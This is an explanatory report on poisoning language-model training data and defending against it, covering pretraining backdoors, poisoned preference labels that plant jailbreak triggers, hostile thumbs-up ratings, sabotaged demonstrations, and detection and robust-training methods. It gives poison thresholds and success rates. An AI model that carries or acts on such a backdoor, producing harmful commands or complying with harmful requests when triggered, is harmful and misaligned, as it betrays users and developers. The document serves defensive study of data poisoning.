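The backdoor did work when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents. How well it worked depended on the trigger. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the harmful command 51% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, those figures were about 2% and 10%.

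Smaller numbers of documents gave weak and erratic results. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. With 50,000, it did so on 0.8%, while a smaller model trained on less text reached 21%. Hu and colleagues had the computing budget for only one run of each setup, so the differences may be mostly chance.

Two of their findings are more worrying than the 250-document result. Later training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, and its success rate rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93% with the natural trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have alerted a developer. But a lone blogger could not post half a million documents, although someone who generates text automatically and has many places to post it perhaps could.

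Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion sections on other people's websites as one place where attackers can plant text. They developed a method to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and filtering. Laboratory numbers need to be corrected for this loss because they include only documents that reach the model. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set may have to post many more.

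### Poisoned preference data

Labelers influence training more directly than web authors do, but they usually control less of the text. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a hostile labeler who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The labeler wants the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

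Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, just over 200 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger word was present, the model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell from about 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations didn't change.

The main model was much harder to backdoor. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, or 3% if the attacker targeted a single topic or the developer trained for longer. The main model trains on answers it writes itself, so the labeler can't choose them. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% would probably be impractical. They also assumed the developer had no quality checks and used the same prompts at both stages, which makes the attack easier than it might be in practice.

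In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model praise or criticize a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without any trigger. They added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the preference data. After three rounds of training, they counted 18 of 24 attempts as successful. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its answers. Criticism was harder to produce, and five attempts almost completely failed.

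Testers would quickly notice a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, so a real attacker would want a weaker effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues gave their attacker more power than most labelers have. The attacker supplied whole answers, and the praise or criticism also went into the written examples used for fine-tuning. When a clean reward model selected among the poisoned model's answers after the early rounds, it seldom selected those that mentioned the target.

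*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of bad data entering at two stages. The researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Some of the bad data were example answers, and the rest were inverted preference labels.

Corrupting 2% of the written examples that teach refusal (90 of 4,500) was enough to give the backdoor a success rate of over 90%. Clean preference training afterward brought that rate close to zero, but it apparently didn't remove the backdoor completely, because a few bad preference labels could bring it back.

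How few depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on the preference records themselves, with no separate reward model:

| Bad written examples (share of refusal examples) | Inverted preference labels | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | DPO | Close to zero |
| none | 2% | DPO | 100% success in a small model |
| 0.5% | up to 1% | DPO | Close to 100% |
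| 2% | none | Reward model | Close to zero |
| none | 5% | Reward model | No meaningful success |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model | The backdoor works |

A company that tests each stage separately could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The attacks combine this way only if they use the same trigger, which requires either two saboteurs who plan together or one person with access to both kinds of work. Sanderson and colleagues also found that inverted labels alone had less effect than Rando and Tramèr found at the same 5%. Different models and data could explain the gap, and it is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a constant.

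Adding clean data may not reliably weaken the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which diluting poisoned fine-tuning data made its effect stronger. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a fondness for owls, and the effect can also occur without an attacker.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

An ordinary chatbot user can type prompts and rate the answers, but can't write training examples or choose which two answers to compare. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user with only these abilities could put a false belief into a model. Their simulated attacker got the model to produce a false statement in some conversations and upvoted those answers.

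In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 rated conversations were hostile. The researchers then asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between a true and a false statement. For an invented animal called a wag, it chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of hostile ratings again mattered more than their share.

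The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. When it was asked open-ended questions about wags or the financial news, its answers reverted to what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers.

Insecure code was the exception. After 200 hostile ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do something it can already do more often than to teach it a new fact. If so, users could more easily reinforce a model's existing faults than use it to spread made-up facts.

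These tests assume that a company trains directly on the ratings. Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine the safeguards of commercial chatbots. Two hundred strange conversations from one account might be easy to spot, but they would be harder to spot if spread over 200 accounts. Another training method, DPO, also produced much smaller effects, with the false statement appearing in 5% of open-ended answers.

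### Bad demonstrations

None of these experiments used recordings of robots or of people working at computers, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how many dishonest demonstrators it would take to spoil a model. The closest evidence is Sanderson and colleagues' test of written examples. Later training suppressed the bad behavior in that test, but a robot trained only by imitation doesn't get that later training.

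Theory gives some reason to expect bad recordings to matter more on long tasks. When a model that imitates people makes a wrong move, it can end up in a situation no demonstrator recorded, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the harm from small errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Even without that effect, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task without a mistake 61% of the time. If bad recordings lower its accuracy to 98% per step, it does so only 36% of the time.

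Clumsiness alone may do little harm, and a demonstrator who fumbles and then fixes the problem might even help. Skipping a step could be worse. For example, an accountant might normally compare two totals before submitting a payment, but skip this whenever the recorder is on. Every recorded payment would still go through, and the final screen would look the same. A model that learns from these recordings may never make the comparison, and the fault would show up only when the totals don't match.

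The effect of such an omission would depend on how many other people demonstrated the same task. *CUA-Suite* contains only about 55 hours of video, so one person who recorded five and a half hours would have supplied a tenth of it, and possibly every example for a particular program.

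## How can developers tell sabotage from mistakes, disagreement and shortcuts?

Developers can often tell who produces bad labels, but the labels alone seldom show why they are bad. Developers can check for bad work before, during and after training, and each check depends on an assumption about what honest work looks like.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose right answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Suppose each labeler gets 20 gold questions with two options each, and the developer flags anyone who gets six or more wrong. If a labeler's error rate is e, the chance of exactly k wrong answers is:

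P(k wrong) = C(20, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 questions the labeler gets wrong. The chance of a flag is the sum of the chances for k = 6 to 20. It is about 1.1% for an honest labeler who makes mistakes 10% of the time, and about 98% for a saboteur who answers wrongly half the time.

Even an accurate test can flag more honest labelers than saboteurs, because honest labelers greatly outnumber saboteurs. If 100 of 10,000 labelers are saboteurs, and a test catches about 98 of them but also flags about 111 of the 9,900 honest labelers, fewer than half of the people flagged are saboteurs. With only 10 saboteurs among the 10,000, about 8% of the people flagged by the same test would be saboteurs.

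The calculation also leaves out labeler gaming. Someone who clicks at random also gets half the answers wrong, so the test flags them as often as it flags a saboteur. If 300 of the 9,900 non-saboteurs click at random, the test flags about 500 people, and only one in five is a saboteur.

The developer could set a higher limit, which spares honest people but misses milder sabotage:

| Labeler | Error rate | Flagged at 6 or more wrong | Flagged at 8 or more wrong |
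|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Reverses one judgment in eight | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Reverses one in four | 30% | 58% | 23% |
| Reverses half, or clicks at random | 50% | 98% | 87% |

Developers can also retest every flagged labeler with 20 new gold questions. In the original example, about 96 of the 98 saboteurs would fail again, along with only one of the 111 honest labelers. The retest works this well because the example assumes that every honest labeler has the same error rate. In practice, an honest labeler who misunderstood the instructions or doesn't know the subject would probably fail both times.

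Adding more questions helps less against mild sabotage. If the developer used 100 questions with known answers and flagged anyone who got 16 or more wrong, it would catch 87 of 100 saboteurs who reverse one judgment in eight, but it would also flag about 395 honest people.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person supplies, which gives 20 questions for 400 labels. The same paper warns against a small pool, because workers notice repeated questions.

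Gold questions need almost indisputable answers, and they have to look like the rest of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using an existing reward model to find the pairs of responses it is most certain about, and having experts check them. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain 10%. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, these questions separated accurate labelers from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

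Gold questions must have clear-cut answers, so developers learn little from them about how someone labels pairs that are hard to judge. In Wu's experiment, false labels did the most damage on those pairs.

### Expert checks and repeated questions

An expert can recheck a sample of a labeler's ordinary work, including the close calls, but two careful people may prefer different answers, so a single disagreement proves very little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many answers a checker would need to inspect to tell an always careful labeler from one who sometimes answers at random. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal checker who knew how the whole population would split on each pair needed roughly 100 to 500 answers per labeler. A labeler might produce 1,000 labels a week, and a company that could afford to have experts recheck several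 hundred of them might as well pay the experts to do the labeling.

Liu and colleagues suggest showing labelers some of the same pairs twice. A careful labeler might make the same choice 95% of the time, while someone clicking at random would do so 50% of the time. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, because it compares their choices only with their own. But it detects only inconsistent work, such as random clicking. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer could also score 95%.

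### Comparing labelers with one another

When several people label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for doing this, using patient records as their example. For questions with two options, it works as follows:

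1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each right answer.
2. Compare each labeler's votes with those guesses to estimate how often the labeler is wrong, separately for each right answer.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving each vote a weight that depends on the labeler's error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a labeler is right with probability a whichever answer is correct, the weight in step 3 is the natural logarithm of a / (1 − a). It is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time and zero for someone who guesses. For someone who is right only 10% of the time, it is −2.20, so their vote for "safe" is strong evidence for "unsafe". *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) therefore distinguishes malicious labelers, whose votes are useful once the method reverses them, from spammers,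 whose votes contain no information because they have no connection with the truth.

Suppose four honest labelers are each right 80% of the time and a fifth, a saboteur, is right 10% of the time. The majority vote is right on 83% of items. Each honest labeler agrees with it 81% of the time and the saboteur only 26% of the time, so the saboteur stands out after the first round. With enough items to learn from, the method can reach about 96% accuracy. Throwing out the saboteur's votes would give only 90%, because they are wrong so often that they help settle the items on which the honest four split evenly.

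Now suppose three of the five are saboteurs who are each right 10% of the time. A simple majority vote is wrong on 82% of items, and the two honest people look like the ones who reverse their answers. The method does worse because it reverses the honest people's votes, making about 98% of the final labels wrong.

More data wouldn't fix this, because the model predicts exactly the same votes if every estimated answer is reversed and every labeler's accuracy becomes their error rate. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that a similar ambiguity affects methods for preference data. The developer has to assume that most labelers are honest or find some right answers another way. Even a few gold questions would show which group was telling the truth.

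The method also assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If three labelers copy one another, the method counts their shared answer as three separate pieces of evidence. Honest labelers can also break this assumption, for example if most of them prefer longer answers.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation with 12 labelers, two of them adversarial. Dawid and Skene's method was more accurate by six to seven percentage points, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when no labeler was adversarial. A simpler rule, which scores each labeler by agreement with the consensus, barely detected the adversarial pair when each item had only three votes. With three votes, the consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, and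 each labeler's own vote made up a third of it.

Preference data are harder to check this way because a developer often has only one judgment per pair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require people to judge the same pair, though different people's pairs must have some answers in common. It jointly estimates a score for each answer and a reliability for each labeler, from 1 (ideal) to −1 (adversarial). In experiments on real and simulated data, the method worked well despite many spammers and despite adversarial workers. It would have little overlap to use in the Anthropic dataset, where people judged only the answers to their own prompts.

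When a dataset has several votes per pair, a developer can weight each vote by the labeler's estimated reliability instead of taking a simple majority. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dawid and Skene's approach, then gives a pair more weight in training if reliable labelers agree on it. It assumes that each comparison has one true preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for every comparison, which is possible only because it assumes that most comparisons are reliable.

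### Tracing harm back to a person

The most direct way to find out whose data made a model behave badly is to train it again without one person's data and see whether it improves. Testing 300 labelers this way takes 300 extra training runs, plus repeats of each, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. One person's effect may be too small to notice, and if two people spoiled the same kind of example, removing either person's data might change almost nothing. Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to judge a labeler reliably from the final model alone, because developers mix each person's labels with so much other data.

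Influence functions estimate the effect of each training example without retraining the model. They calculate how the model's error on a small set of trusted examples would change if that training example counted slightly more. A developer could then add up the estimates for all the examples a person labeled.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested such estimates on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They reversed 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favor longer answers. The estimates ranked a reversed label as more harmful than an untouched one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels altered to favor flattery, the figure was 71%.

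They then applied the method to labels from the Anthropic dataset that they hadn't altered. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method is a good way to decide which labels to recheck first, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, since 38 of the suspicious labels were right and 15 were ties.

The computing time is manageable. Processing 100,000 examples took 11.1 hours, and the influence estimates then took about a minute and a half. The trusted examples are a bigger problem. As few as 50 were enough in one test, but Min and colleagues had chosen them to expose a bias they already knew about. When they took the trusted examples from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The estimates are also approximate and may be less accurate for larger models.

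*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) applied the same idea to people, using influence estimates to identify suspicious workers and remove them before combining the remaining answers. This substantially reduced the errors that simulated attackers caused. But the method measures harm rather than motive, so it could also flag a conscientious labeler who does a lot of harm by always preferring longer answers.

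### Review by people

Companies also pay people to check suspicious work. Cox obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. The instructions mainly concern contractors who use AI to do their tasks, which can get them dismissed. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or other AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate.

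Instead, the instructions tell reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and work finished very quickly. This is sensible advice, since each clue alone would implicate many innocent people. If 20% of honest contractors used a lot of dashes, 10% worked unusually fast and 10% repeated themselves, only 0.2% would do all three, provided the habits were unrelated. But they may well be related, since an experienced contractor might both work fast and reuse phrases.

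The instructions also forbid reviewers from telling contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Any of these checks gets weaker once people know what it looks for. But the secrecy also means that a wrongly accused contractor can't respond to the evidence, and reviewers may not find out about their own mistakes. When people posted an example in a chat channel and asked whether it was AI, the answer was usually yes, one contractor told Cox, but the people answering didn't necessarily know.

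These clues would do little to identify a saboteur who only picks between two answers, since the saboteur leaves no writing to examine. A reviewer would have to judge the answers again, and a different choice could simply reflect honest disagreement.

### Honest minorities who look like spammers

Most of these methods treat disagreement with other labelers as a sign of bad work. On questions of taste or values, excluding people for disagreeing can remove those whose views the developer wanted. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) found three kinds of people who differed from the majority when rating whether comments were toxic: spammers, people who made occasional mistakes, and people who interpreted the comments differently.

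*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that recorded which labelers were spammers. In the first, 123 people each rated the same 350 items for safety, and 19 of them were spammers. The second was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were spammers.

The filters worked best when they removed very few people. Once they removed more than about 5%, the average rating moved away from the honest labelers' average. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest.

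The filters did badly because they screened for the wrong behavior. Most real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks "No" will agree with the majority fairly often if "No" is the most common answer, while a thoughtful person with unusual opinions will agree less often. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as gold questions and the time people spend on each task.

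Filtering out labelers can change what a model learns to treat as harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labelers from their data, which changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences. If so, removing them may be an improvement, but whoever sets the filter still has considerable influence over the result.

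Some developers have chosen to filter very little. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which researchers didn't filter workers by how much they agreed and banned only a small number for very poor data. This protects people with minority views, but it would also protect a saboteur whose data wasn't bad enough to get them banned.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate right answer for each group of labelers, such as an age group, and counts people as unreliable only if they disagree with their own group. In simulations where a fifth of labelers belonged to a minority, its estimates of labelers' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumed one right answer for everyone. NUTMEG was less accurate about the minority's answers than the majority's because some items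 had too few minority labels.

NUTMEG also requires a group label for each person, and it treats each group's shared view as sincere. If a developer grouped people by occupation and most of the translators reversed their judgments to protect their jobs, NUTMEG would record the reversed judgments as the translators' real views.

### Knowledge that people leave out

Withheld expertise is harder to detect than a false label because it leaves no wrong answer to find. If a financial adviser leaves tax out of a rubric, a gold question can catch the omission only if the developer already knows that tax belongs there. An influence function can estimate the effect of each criterion the adviser wrote, but not of one missing from the data.

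Developers can ask several experts to write rubrics for the same task without consulting one another. If nine of ten advisers include tax, the gap in the tenth rubric is easy to spot and fill, though its writer may only have been in a hurry. If all ten leave tax out, comparing the rubrics won't reveal the gap. Liu and colleagues study a related problem, where a company can't see how much effort a labeler puts in and pays a bonus based on checks of the work. Those checks need labels to compare, and there is no label for something a labeler left out.

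An employer may have better evidence than a company that hires contractors, because it can compare recorded work with other work by the same person. For example, an accountant's old files might show a routine check that the accountant stopped doing on the day recording began. That could be a sign of sabotage, but the accountant might also have hurried because being watched made them nervous.

### What could establish intent

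The table compares hypothetical labelers in a simplified case with two options per question. When trying their best, they would all make mistakes 10% of the time and give the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time.

| Behavior | Gold questions right | Same answer on repeats | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 90% | 95% | Normal |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | Short |
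| Guesses on a quarter of tasks | 80% | 75% | Somewhat short |
| Reverses one judgment in eight at random | 80% | 75% | Normal |
| Reverses every judgment | 10% | 95% | Normal |

A rater who deliberately picks the worse of two answers on occasional, random tasks leaves the same pattern of choices as one who occasionally guesses, because half of all guesses are the reverse of what the rater would have chosen. Only the time differs, since a saboteur has to read both answers to know which is worse. Time is weak evidence, though, because a rater who spends longer on a task may be reading or taking a break.

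Someone who reverses every answer is much easier to identify. A random clicker has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 18 or more of 20 gold questions wrong, so a person who does that almost certainly recognized the right answers. They may be innocent, for example if they thought the task was to mark the worse answer. The developer can ask them or explain the instructions again, and if the reversals continue, an honest misunderstanding becomes much less likely.

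A sudden change in someone's answers after a pay cut or a layoff announcement doesn't prove that they meant to do harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that working conditions may systematically shift a labeler's judgments. A tired or upset person could start choosing differently without intending any sabotage.

Stronger evidence would come from outside the labels, such as messages in which people agree on what to spoil, or an admission like the one the contractor made to Cox. A developer can leave labels out of training without such evidence, because it only has to show that they are bad. It should have much more evidence than that before it accuses someone of sabotage or ends their contract for it.

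Researchers have almost no confirmed cases to test a detector on. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and used the only two they found that were still available with both individual answers and known spammers. In both, other people had decided who the spammers were, and no one was labeled a saboteur.

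## How can training tolerate bad data that nobody catches?

Developers can reduce the harm from bad data without knowing who supplied it, mainly by limiting each contributor's influence on the result. But methods based on agreement can also discard something true that only one person knew.

| Defense | General damage | A planted behavior | Rare but correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per item | Mostly stops it if saboteurs are few and can't choose their items | Stops it if honest people judge the same items | Lost if most labelers don't know the answer |
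| Caps, medians and trimmed averages | Limit what one person can do | Weak against a group | Often lost |
| Separate models that vote | Limit it, at some cost in accuracy | Stop it up to a provable limit | Lost if few of the models learned it |
| A small trusted set | Can help even if most data is bad | Helps only if the set covers that behavior | Kept if the set covers it |
| Filters | Remove crude cases | Remove crude cases | Some of it discarded |
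| Later training on clean data | Probably repairs much of it | Unreliable | Mostly kept |
| Tests of the finished model | Usually reveal it | Often miss it | Unaffected |

### Several labels for each item

A developer can have five people label every item and keep the majority answer. Suppose honest labelers are always right, hostile ones are always wrong, and a share h of the labels is hostile and spread at random. An item comes out wrong if at least three of its five labels are hostile:

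P(wrong) = 10h³(1 − h)² + 5h⁴(1 − h) + h⁵

This gives about 0.9% when 10% of labels are hostile and 16% when 30% are. With one label per item, the figures would be 10% and 30%.

Five labels cost five times as much as one, so a fixed budget covers a fifth as many items. The developer can save some of that money by stopping as soon as three labelers agree, which gives the same result as collecting all five labels. With 10% hostile labels, this takes 3.3 labels per item on average.

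Honest labelers also make mistakes. If they are right 80% of the time and saboteurs submit the opposite of what they believe, the majority label is wrong on 11% of items when saboteurs supply 10% of the labels, compared with 6% when there are no saboteurs.

If saboteurs coordinate, collecting five labels per item can be worse than collecting one. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) points out that workers on many open platforms choose their own tasks. Saboteurs who supply 10% of the labels could therefore provide three of the five labels on each item they attack and none on the rest. They would control 17% of the items, compared with 10% if each item had a single label. With 30% of the labels, they would control half the items. Assigning tasks at random prevents this, and saboteurs who supply 10% of the labels would again control only about 0.9% of the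 items.

Extra labels on the same pair can also stop a planted behavior. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a labeler rewarded harmful answers to requests that contained a secret word. Four honest people judging the same pair would outvote such a labeler. Thousands of honest labels on other pairs wouldn't help, because none of those pairs contains the word.

But the majority can also outvote the only labeler who is right. If one of five labelers is a pharmacist who knows that two drugs are dangerous together, and the other four don't know this, the majority answer is wrong. The developer could send questions about drugs only to pharmacists, but each saboteur has more influence in a small pool.

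### Limits on one person's influence

A cap on how many items each person may label keeps a fast worker from dominating a dataset, but only if each account belongs to a different person. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a common fraud in which someone creates many fake workers to compete for tasks. With a cap of 1% per account, a person with 30 accounts could supply 30% of the labels. Employers and vendors that check identities are better protected than open platforms.

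Raters can also gain influence by giving too many top marks. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a spammer who gives half of all items top marks when only a tenth deserve them. A method that adds up the marks would give this spammer more weight than an honest rater, so the paper's method allows each rater the same number of top items.

For numerical scores, developers can replace the average with a median or a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest scores first. Suppose five reviewers score a recorded demonstration out of 10:

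| Scores | Average | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 8, 0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 8, 0, 0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 7 |

Dropping one score at each end protects against one saboteur, and the median protects against two. Neither can tell a saboteur's 0 from a 0 given by the only reviewer who noticed that the demonstrator skipped a safety check. (Differential privacy also has trouble with large coordinated groups.)

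### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that guarantees a limit on each training example's influence. The method splits the training data into slices that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each slice, and has the models vote on every answer. Each example is used to train only one model, so one bad example can change at most one vote.

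Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the winning answer stays the same unless someone adds or removes more examples than about half the lead. If 700 models choose A and 300 choose B, the lead is 400, and adding or removing fewer than 200 examples can't change the result. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

The guarantee makes no assumption about what the bad data look like, so it also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The price is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and how much tampering it could withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer on half of the test images:

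| Slices | Accuracy | Images added or removed | Accuracy if only labels can be false | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | no guarantee for half the images | 89% | 392 |

The results are much better when attackers can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need to be split. A labeler who judges answers that someone else wrote is in a similar position. Still, 392 labels are less than 1% of the total. If 300 people had each labeled an equal share of the images, the guarantee would cover two saboteurs.

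A developer who knows who supplied each label could do better by keeping all of a person's work in one slice. Suppose 306 labelers are divided among 51 models, six to each. If 41 models choose A and 10 choose B, no 15 labelers could change the answer, because even if each controlled a different model, A would still win 26 to 25. But if only two of the 306 read Icelandic, at most two models would learn from them about Icelandic answers, and the other 49 would decide the vote.

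More slices also require training more models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from far fewer slices by calculating how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that a single false label can control it. So far, the exact calculation works only for very wide neural networks. There may also be little room for improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, even the best defense could tolerate only a constant multiple of the bad data that this kind of voting can, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible.

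Language models are harder to protect this way because each token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish a guarantee that nothing in an answer will change from a guarantee that a particular harmful phrase won't appear. The first is stricter than most users need, since a different opening word is usually harmless. For models trained on preference data, they could give this stricter guarantee for only eight tokens. But in tests of practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is the cost of running the system, because every model has to help produce every answer.

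Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid that drawback by using the group of models only to write training data. They train one model on each supplier's data, have the models jointly write new answers, and train a single new model on those answers. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and the method then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If one supplier's model gives a token a 40% chance and another's gives it 2%, it gets 2% before rescaling, compared with 21% under a plain average.

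In one of their experiments, the finished model could still classify users' requests and gave less of the unsafe medical advice introduced by the training data. The method can withstand a supplier whose every example is bad. But it assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one harmful behavior, and it can't distinguish a correct fact about a rare disease from a planted falsehood if only one supplier teaches it. Narang and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require every model to agree, which helps with skills that several suppliers teach, but not with those that only one teaches.

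### A small trusted set

Voting fails once most of the data is bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a developer can sometimes still find the right answer with a few verified examples. Bad data that closely resembles honest data can't move the result far, while bad data that differs sharply forms a separate cluster. If 30% of the data is honest, at most three separate clusters can be that large. The method therefore produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and the developer uses the verified examples to choose among them.

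Suppose a third of labelers are honest and right 80% of the time, a third reverse their judgments, and a third always pick the longer answer. An expert then judges 20 pairs. On average, the honest labelers will match the expert on 16, the reversers on 4, and those who pick the longer answer on about 10 if length is unrelated to quality. Twenty expert judgments are usually enough to tell which group to learn from, even though two-thirds of the labelers are unreliable.

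The guarantee is weaker for the models that matter here. When estimating an average, the possible error roughly doubles as the honest share falls from 40% to 10%, which may be tolerable. But Charikar and colleagues call their bound "essentially vacuous" for a basic classifier trained with a logistic formula, because a model that gives every answer a 50% chance already satisfies it. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form, so the bound probably guarantees little about reward models. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier methods could produce only inaccurate lists of candidates, so a large error remained even when trusted examples were used to choose among them.

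Steinhardt and colleagues applied the same approach to paid raters. Most raters may be hostile and may collude, but the reliable ones have to make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking of the items. The manager rates some items too. If β is the share of items to select, α the share of reliable raters, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the work required is roughly:

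- 1 / (βε²) ratings by the manager
- 1 / (βα³ε⁴) ratings by each rater

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. By their estimate, selecting the best half of the items with a loss of at most 0.1 takes 200 ratings from the manager, however large the dataset is. But if 40% of raters are reliable, each rater would have to do more than 300,000 ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues think that number is probably higher than necessary, so their result is more useful as evidence that the problem can be solved than as a plan for a labeling project.

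One easily copied part of the method is having the manager rate items after everyone else has finished. Labelers then can't learn to recognize the check questions, as they can with gold questions.

Small trusted sets are much less useful against a planted behavior. If 0.5% of preference pairs contain a secret trigger, a developer who checks 200 random pairs would see about one of them, and could easily take it for an ordinary mistake.

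### Filters and records of where data came from

For text collected from the web, developers rely heavily on automatic filters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculate how accurate a filter would have to be to stop an attack like Souly and colleagues', which used 250 poisoned documents. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs developers to collect 250,000 of them for 250 to survive. Those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

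Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extremely accurate filters can let through enough poison to compromise a model. But the filter in their example makes the attacker do a thousand times as much work, which would stop most bloggers acting alone. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any in the original study, and to teach it behaviors worse than writing gibberish.

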